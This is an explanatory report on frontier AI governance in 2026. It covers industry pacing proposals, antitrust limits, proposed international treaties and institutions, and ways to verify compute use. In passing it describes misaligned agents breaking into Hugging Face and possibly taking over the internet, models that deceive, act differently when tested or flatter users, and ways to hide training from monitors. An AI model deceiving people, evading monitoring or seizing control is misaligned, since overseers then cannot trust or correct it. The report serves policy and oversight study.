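Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, who checks whether its controls work as intended. A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it.

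Five of the nine frontier developers signed the accord, along with the chip designer Nvidia. The four Chinese developers (Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek) did not sign it. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI did not sign it either, although they signed the EU's code of practice.

### Amodei's plan to slow development

Before the accord, some of the same executives had campaigned publicly for a slower pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that July's break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

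Amodei does not want training to stop. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct such behaviour. His plan has three steps.

| Step | What companies would do | What governments would need to do |
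|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside experts continuous access similar to an employee's | Nothing at first, but a law could make every company take part |
| Coordination in democracies | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Mediate, waive some antitrust rules or regulate |
| Global coordination | Follow limits that governments negotiate | Reach an agreement with China and verify compliance |

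Embedded evaluators would work inside a company, much as regulators' staff sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Their reports could warn rivals of cheating early enough for a self-enforcing agreement to work. But the evaluators would have to report violations without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

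Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed both commitments but wrote that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, partly because each had intellectual property to protect.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of coordination in democracies. Companies might agree that once a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified safety checks before any further development. They could also agree to limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

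Global coordination is the hardest part of the plan because Amodei combines it with pressure on China. He wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that a secure lead would let American companies be careful. But a Chinese developer could see the plan as a request to slow down while its rivals' advantage grows. The controls might help Washington bargain if it offered to relax them in return for restraint, but Amodei wants to keep them while the two governments talk.

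Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Product releases continued, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

### Anthropic's delay and its case for legislation

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and more progress on alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

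Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. Anthropic should lose less than that, because it is continuing smaller research projects during the delay.

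Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the old and new dates, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. Anthropic had also told prospective investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. No AI law covers the promise, but this disclosure gives it some force and makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a share prospectus can have consequences under securities law.

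Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The prisoner's dilemma would predict this difference, because a company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals.

The longer wait is part of an outline for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also limit how far AI could improve itself without human involvement.

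Finally, regulators could block the training or use of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute and would let an agency set the thresholds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). States could pass stricter rules, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence.

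Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that even one company backing out of a voluntary promise could endanger the public. A federal law would solve that problem among American developers, but not between American and Chinese ones. Mowshowitz supports legislation but doubts that risk reports alone would restrain a company that wanted to evade the rules. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

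### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies could relax as safety methods improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

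OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate it differently. For example, if one company divides text into longer pieces than another, their figures are not directly comparable.

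OpenAI said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It now plans to publish its perplexity results over time to encourage a common measure.

Those results would show rivals how capable OpenAI's models are, but not whether the company is keeping its safety promises. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities can make a close race more dangerous. UA.News also notes that OpenAI did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September, OpenAI had called for international technical standards covering both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

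### Commercial motives

Some critics think the companies want rules that protect them from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that large companies could afford to comply with Amodei's plan but new ones could not. It also questions the evaluators' independence. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR, a non-profit evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

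These ties give evaluators a reason to publish their evidence, but they do not show that METR's findings favour Anthropic. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company calling for a slowdown.

The effect on competition would depend on the capability threshold at which the rules began to apply. A high threshold would spare most new companies but could stop one about to catch up with the leaders. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation that Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators. According to UA.News, he argues that companies usually do this slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI rules is public.

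Amodei can believe in the danger and also expect to profit from the rules. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay, but the rise is weak evidence of his motives, or even of investors' view of the delay. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day because it was joining several global share indexes.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Three American developers might each welcome an agreement not to train a model above a certain capability for six months, because it would remove the fear of falling behind. But the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, protects customers by prohibiting agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could treat this one as a restriction on output, like an agreement among carmakers to make fewer cars.

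When competitors agree to a restriction whose only purpose is to limit competition, courts automatically condemn it as "naked". If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification would probably not save an agreement that a court considered naked. Companies would face less legal risk if they shared safety research but each set its own timetable.

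Even under the more flexible test, courts may give little weight to safety arguments, because the benefits they consider are benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging poor work.

Subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay. The four named plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow development, reducing the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes supportive replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the day the essay appeared, and a July statement in which senior employees of several companies asked governments to support a global slowdown.

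The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask the government for regulation. They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint as quoted by CBS News. To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement. That may be difficult if their main evidence is a series of public posts that support a general idea but set no common limit or timetable.

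Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay and asked the government to mediate between companies or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. They may have had different activities in mind, since sharing information about a dangerous flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit how fast companies develop AI.

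Officials in Washington have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep competitors out. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow for safety work but offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

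Antitrust experts gave similar advice in November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether rivals who coordinated a slowdown for safety should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One panelist recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. Another preferred regulation to an exemption because the leading developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks themselves.

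Such guidance could be modelled on a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats. It could cover information about dangerous AI behaviour, but not necessarily an agreement on the pace of development. It also would not prevent private lawsuits such as the subscribers' case, because guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their own powers.

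A law that ordered each developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the government and would not need to agree with one another. But Congress could not impose that duty on a developer that operated only in China. If Chinese and American companies made a private agreement instead, they might also have to answer to European regulators under the effects principle.

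## Proposed international institutions for AI

Companies cannot lawfully or reliably bind one another, but their governments could create an institution to do it, and researchers have proposed many. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, who found seven models in the literature. These range from panels that build scientific consensus to agencies that enforce restrictions, often based on the IAEA. None of these designs has been implemented, and a coherent design does not show that the United States or China would accept it.

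### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify national regulators, much as international bodies audit aviation authorities. The organization would set minimum standards and check that each state had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them. It would monitor companies directly only in states that asked for help. An American developer would therefore open its laboratories to American officials rather than to foreign inspectors, who might learn its secrets. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

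The duty would apply to companies through national licences. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a state would require a licence for every training run above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, every company that trains with more than a set amount of compute, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not sell computing to an unlicensed developer and would have to report customers who trained frontier models. To hide a project, a developer would then need its own secret data centre or an operator willing to risk its licence.

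Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to them. A stricter version makes these bans a condition of certification, so each member must write them into its own law. Violators would then be punished by default, whereas countries usually have to find the political will to punish them. A government that wanted to exempt a violator would have to change its law and risk losing its own certification.

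Suppose a company in state A trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP but skips the safety evaluation that its licence requires, and a former employee tells the government of state C. C cannot send inspectors to A, so it passes the evidence to A's regulator. The regulator can demand the company's records, compare them with the data centre's reports and suspend the licence. If the regulator acts, A keeps its certificate. If it does nothing, C can complain to the International AI Organization, whose auditors would examine the regulator's conduct. The organization's board could then withdraw A's certificate. Under the stricter version, every member would have to stop buying A's AI products and stop selling it chips.

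That penalty would fall on all of A's AI companies, including those that had obeyed the rules. They would have good reason to press their government for reform, as banks did in Morse's account of the Financial Action Task Force. But a board might hesitate to impose such a large penalty over one training run. Trager and colleagues also suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for states advanced in nuclear technology. The United States and China would then help judge complaints against themselves.

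The design is weakest if state A is the United States. Members that decertified it would lose access to many of the best models and Nvidia's chips, which might hurt them more than the United States. European governments gave way over the minimum tax when they had less to lose. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, others might follow until the strict version collapsed into the weaker one, "if it survived at all". They suggest a small group of willing states could start the system and expand it later. This could influence states that need the members' markets, but Nordhaus's simulations of climate clubs suggest that a small club would put little pressure on a large outsider.

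The plan covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds under its own authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. A government could therefore evade the rules by taking over a project. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to change because software is harder to control than physical goods.

### A halt led by the United States and China

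*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; published in conference proceedings in July 2026) contains a full draft treaty that would ban much of what Trager and colleagues would license. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and believe that nobody is on course to make superintelligence safe before someone builds it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed stopping training above a set amount of compute. The 2025 draft adds controls on chips and research.

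| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report code and data first; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

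The ban would begin below the amount of training compute that developers have already used. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars. Each member state would have to pass laws applying the limits to its companies.

#### Chips and research

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed just under the chip limit could therefore train small models but would struggle to train a banned one. The chip limit is far lower than the threshold in the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which begins at about 760 chips of similar capacity.

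States would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and would update the register every 90 days after that. Companies could keep their chips, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into larger monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows more time than the treaty text. States would register the largest clusters on the first day and clusters of 100 chips by day 100, but clusters of about 16 chips only in the second year.

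Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, which 16 H100s could supply in nine days.

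The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. National agencies would penalise researchers who did banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would have a right to asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which they consider few enough to track. They admit that a small team with ordinary computers and a new approach to AI would be much harder to find.

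#### Breaches, outsiders and withdrawal

An Executive Council would run the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. Either country could therefore block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state cannot refuse an inspection.

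Other parts of the draft make up for some of this. Both countries would have inspectors at monitored data centres, receive everything the technical body learned and continue to spy on each other. If one concluded that the other was building superintelligence, the treaty would let it act without the council's permission.

Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions" against any state, member or not, that was trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. A non-member would have made no such promise and might retaliate.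 The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies when an armed attack occurs, and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also expects that states could enforce an agreed ban themselves, without a global police force. That keeps the institution small but leaves the most dangerous decisions to the governments with the strongest militaries.

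A state could leave the halt on 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. A government that had decided to race would gain little by obeying these terms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a similar compute cap signed by China and the NATO countries, and warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

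Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. That is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead if an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up. But a longer notice period would give the remaining members more time to respond if the departing state itself planned to race.

The two papers also differ on how a halt should end. Scher and colleagues would keep it until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They list conditions that governments might choose for ending it, such as a strong record of solving alignment problems. Finke found that no treaty in a survey of arms control and environmental agreements specified when its goal would be complete. Finke would set a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the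 limit. That might reassure a government that feared giving up AI permanently, but companies could use the period to prepare for the limit to rise.

#### Stages, costs and an assumption that has aged

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, and they describe a hypothetical series of steps. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on essential services. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. Limits and trial inspections would come next, followed by the treaty. The world would use the halt to solve the safety and social problems, and only then build superintelligence. The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September resembles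 the secure lines in the second step, but neither government has agreed to announce training runs.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has large drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. This argument may persuade a government that already believes the danger is that high, but it gives a more sceptical government no reason to surrender a lead. They also concede that the political will for their proposal does not exist.

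The draft treaty lets existing models run because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do so, a treaty would have to control how people used them as well as how they trained them, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Amodei now says that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. If governments adopted the draft unchanged, thousands of permitted agents could keep searching for the better training methods that the treaty forbids human researchers to develop.

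### A single joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that governments build the most advanced AI together through a single consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost any mental task. Member states would ban all other advanced AI development, leave narrow systems alone and share the project's benefits fairly among themselves.

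A company such as Google or Moonshot AI would have to stop its frontier work. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the consortium would recruit researchers from around the world, and that a global cap on compute would keep it from having to race. The consortium would build more powerful systems only after world leaders and experts had decided this was safe. The cap would need much the same chip registers and inspections as a halt. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether states would agree or what rules would enforce the ban.

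Other proposals are less exclusive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield proposes a US-led partnership between companies and allied governments, alongside an inspection agency and an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An allied project would be easier to set up than a global one, but China would probably see it as a stronger competitor. Some researchers want a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, for safety research. This would be even easier to set up, but it would not by itself stop any company from racing. Scher and colleagues mention that a jointly monitored project might follow a long halt.

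A monopoly would remove the pressure to cut corners to stay ahead, but it would also put the most powerful technology in the world under one management. If the project succeeded and its directors then broke their promise to share the benefits, a member that had given up its own developers would have little leverage. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, raises the same doubt about benefit-sharing deals in general, since a state that is behind may fear that the leader will withdraw its promise once the gap is wide enough. The country hosting the data centres could also seize them.

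*Taking control* answers that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of AI, which private companies do not offer. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison, warning that one to ten people might control a superintelligence built under current conditions. A board of many governments looks safer than that, but its votes would matter only as long as the staff, the host country and the AI itself obeyed them. The proposals do not explain what the members could do if one of these refused.

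### Strengthening the bodies that already exist

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward*, doubt that governments should create a powerful new body. Rivalry between states makes agreement difficult, and existing international institutions already have overlapping roles and struggle to adapt. A new body would add to the overlap, which already lets companies "forum shop" among several organisations that write technical standards.

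Critics object in particular to an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear safeguards deal with a fairly well-defined problem, whereas AI raises many loosely connected ones, from biased software to weapons. An agency with authority over all of them would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies, and its mandate could soon be out of date. Large companies would also have strong commercial reasons to try to capture it.

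Roberts and colleagues would instead improve coordination among existing international bodies, so that if political disputes blocked progress in one forum, it could continue in another. An expert organisation would supply common goals and evidence. The OECD could fill this role for economic and social questions until a more representative body was ready, perhaps at the request of the G20 group of large economies, which had given it similar work on tax. Shared standards would reach companies when governments made them law or when they became normal practice in the industry.

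Roberts and colleagues model their proposal on climate policy. After the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, governments relied less on one central agreement and more on separate action by states, cities and companies. Roberts and colleagues admit that AI involves more rivalry than climate does, and that participants could shirk or break their promises. They also report that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools.

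The problem for frontier AI is that nobody would rule on breaches or penalize them. In the experiments and treaty statistics described earlier, review without penalties had little effect. The comparison with climate also fails if a single reckless developer can undo the benefits of everyone else's restraint.

Some arguments against a central agency are weaker if the agency has a narrow job. Roberts and colleagues say that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. That is true of software, but advanced chips depend on a handful of suppliers. An agency that dealt only with very large training runs would also not need authority over biased hiring software.

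Their case is stronger for building knowledge and trust. Since they wrote, the UN has set up a scientific panel that could supply some of the shared evidence they wanted. Governments could strengthen such bodies now and still negotiate a separate agreement on frontier AI.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Rivals might restrain one another without any institution. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one state tried to dominate through AI, others would sabotage its project. These states might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The three called this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading powers.

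Deterrence through the threat of sabotage doesn't require anyone to join an agreement or follow a formal rule. It puts pressure on a company because its data centre could be a target, which gives its home government a reason to restrain or protect it. In the repeated game described earlier, an agreement fails if one period of cheating wins the race for good. A credible threat of sabotage could prevent a cheater from winning that way.

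The threat works only if the attacker knows when to strike. The rival may already have the feared system if the attacker waits too long, but striking too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial product. Satellites can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a better training method could leave no visible sign. An attack might also destroy the buildings while copies of the model survived elsewhere. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing there, and a stolen or hidden model would be easier to move than uranium.

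Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that companies build large data centres away from cities so that fewer people would die in an attack. Clear warnings would reduce the risk of a mistake, but the rivals would first have to agree on which projects were too dangerous and find a way to observe them, which are two of the hardest parts of a treaty.

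Scher and colleagues would include the threat of sabotage in their agreement, whose compute limits and inspectors would give an attacker better evidence. But no neutral judge would rule before the attack, and a government could still misread the evidence or exaggerate it to justify attacking a competitor's industry. If the United States and China advanced at the same pace, they might see no reason to strike each other, even if both were approaching a system that neither could control.

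### AI agents built to follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building part of a treaty's enforcement into AI agents. A state would use agents that follow its instructions unless an instruction, or a step towards carrying it out, would break a specified treaty. The idea extends earlier work by O'Keefe and others on agents that follow domestic law.

The paper warns that an AI agent loyal to a government but indifferent to law might break a treaty to help that government, even if no official had ordered it to. Other states could not tell whether the breach was ordered or accidental, and might assume it was ordered. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell a journalist about them, but such an agent would do neither.

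Suppose states A and D sign a treaty that forbids their AI agents to enter each other's power grids. An official in A asks an agent to find out how D's grid would cope with a heatwave, and the quickest method is to break into the grid's control system. A treaty-following agent would first look for clauses that its plan might breach. It would then interpret them, using the rulings of any tribunal the treaty had created, and estimate the chance that the plan was illegal. If the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse that step and might suggest using public data instead.

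If states' AI agents refused to cheat, some agreements could be easier to accept because they might require fewer intrusive inspections. The paper suggests that a treaty could also limit very rapid, automated AI research, which would matter for frontier developers because their own agents now do much of their work. But the proposal focuses on agents that states use and leaves private companies for later. It would add little to a ban on certain training runs unless developers also had to use agents that refused to help with those runs.

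AI systems are now good enough at legal reasoning to make the idea worth considering. In a 2025 international law competition for students, judges who did not know that some entries were written by AI gave those entries average to superior marks, with a few close to full marks. The judges found the AI entries weaker in substantive legal analysis than in organisation and clarity. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might choose the reading of a treaty that suited its own government. A model's written reasoning also does not always show how it reached its answer.

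*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that this last problem may not be fatal. States could test an agent on many cases until they all accepted its answers, much as people judge a court by its decisions without reading the judges' minds. However, some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A could also show D a well-behaved agent and then secretly run a different one, so D would still need a way to check which system A was using. The design therefore protects better against an agent that breaks a treaty by itself than against a government that wants to cheat.

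### Where each design is most likely to fail

Most of these designs also depend on a way to monitor what developers are doing. The table omits this shared problem and lists the main weakness each design would still have if monitoring worked.

| Design | Treatment of states that stay out | Who decides on a breach | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of states | No trade in AI products or chips | The new organization's board | Members would harm themselves by decertifying the United States |
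| US–China halt | No chips, then sanctions, sabotage or force | The two countries by consensus, or either one alone | Each can block a finding against itself, which leaves force as the remedy |
| Joint project | A ban on rival projects, with enforcement left open | Not specified | Nobody outside the project would be strong enough to check it |
| Stronger existing bodies | Peer pressure | No single body | A state or company that races pays no penalty |
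| Threat of sabotage | The same threat that every state faces | Each state for itself | Rivals have no agreed point at which an attack is justified |
| Treaty-following agents | None | The agent first, then any tribunal the treaty creates | A government can choose to use other agents |

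## Tests of whether compliance could be verified

States will hesitate to restrain their own AI developers unless they can tell whether rivals are doing the same. Nuclear negotiators had this problem too. According to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the type that required intrusive checks. An AI agreement might likewise cover only what governments know how to verify.

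If states A and D agreed to limit training, A's inspectors would need to find out where D's advanced chips are, what they are computing and what the resulting models can do. D would report on all this, but according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The table lists the main ways to check D's reports.

| Method | What it can reveal | How intrusive it is | Whether it works today |
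|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other outside intelligence | Large data centres | Low, as it needs no consent | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspection | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | High | Yes, but it shows little about what chips compute |
| Chip registers | Who should have each chip | Moderate | Nearly, for new chips |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Low | Nearly |
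| Power and network monitoring | Whether chips are doing the declared work | High | Only in laboratory tests |
| Attestation by hardware | Which program a chip ran | Low, if it keeps secrets safe | On a small scale |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Low for the site, risky for the person | Yes, but unpredictably |

### Finding the chips

Satellites can observe a state without its permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that they reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's software recognised every data centre above that level in a set of satellite images and missed all four below it. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones look much like other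 commercial buildings.

Sales records and company documents can help track AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's list of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

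A chip register would be easiest to keep for new chips, because few companies make them. Registering the millions already in use would be harder, because their owners would have to declare them.

Timing signals could also help to verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Several servers can narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Such a network could show that a registered chip had left the country, but it could not find chips that never replied.

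Whistleblowers can reveal projects that leave little physical trace. The UN document lists legal protection for whistleblowers among its main mechanisms, alongside software and hardware. But smaller projects employ fewer people who might report them.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre today, but without special tools they can learn almost nothing about what those chips are calculating, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

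Power measurements can help show whether a GPU is training a model or running a finished one, because the two draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier experiments that taught software to tell these patterns apart. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current flowing into a GPU, and their software was 97 per cent accurate on types of model it had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips' own sensors and reached 98 per cent across nine types of GPU. When both teams tried to disguise training, the software still detected most disguises, but Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 per cent for one of them.

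Kimpson tried the opposite approach, teaching software to recognize permitted work and flag anything else. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the test day, the chip switched between running a model and hidden training. The software detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

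One false alarm is too few to give a precise rate, but if 10,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour. They would need an automatic second check, and the two governments would need an agreed way to distinguish faults from cheating. Cheating would become less risky if both sides dismissed anomalies as errors. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical error as a deliberate violation.

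The test was also much easier than monitoring a frontier developer. The model had 168 million parameters and ran on a single chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The monitor depended on a good recording of permitted work. If the recording left out some of that work, constant alarms exposed the mistake, but if it was corrupt, the monitor could silently miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the set-up closely.

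#### Records that keep secrets

Other methods check the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would compute a hash of all this traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. A would keep the hashes and D would keep the data. Later, A could pick hashes at random and require D to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check it against D's account of the work.

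Cryptography can let A check whether D kept to the limit without seeing D's training methods. As Lawfare explains, one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove that the result is genuine without revealing the data.

Random checks can catch cheating without covering every record. If 0.1 per cent of D's records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handled. But the method assumes all traffic passes through the device, so guards or sensors would have to make sure the site had no other connection. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself.

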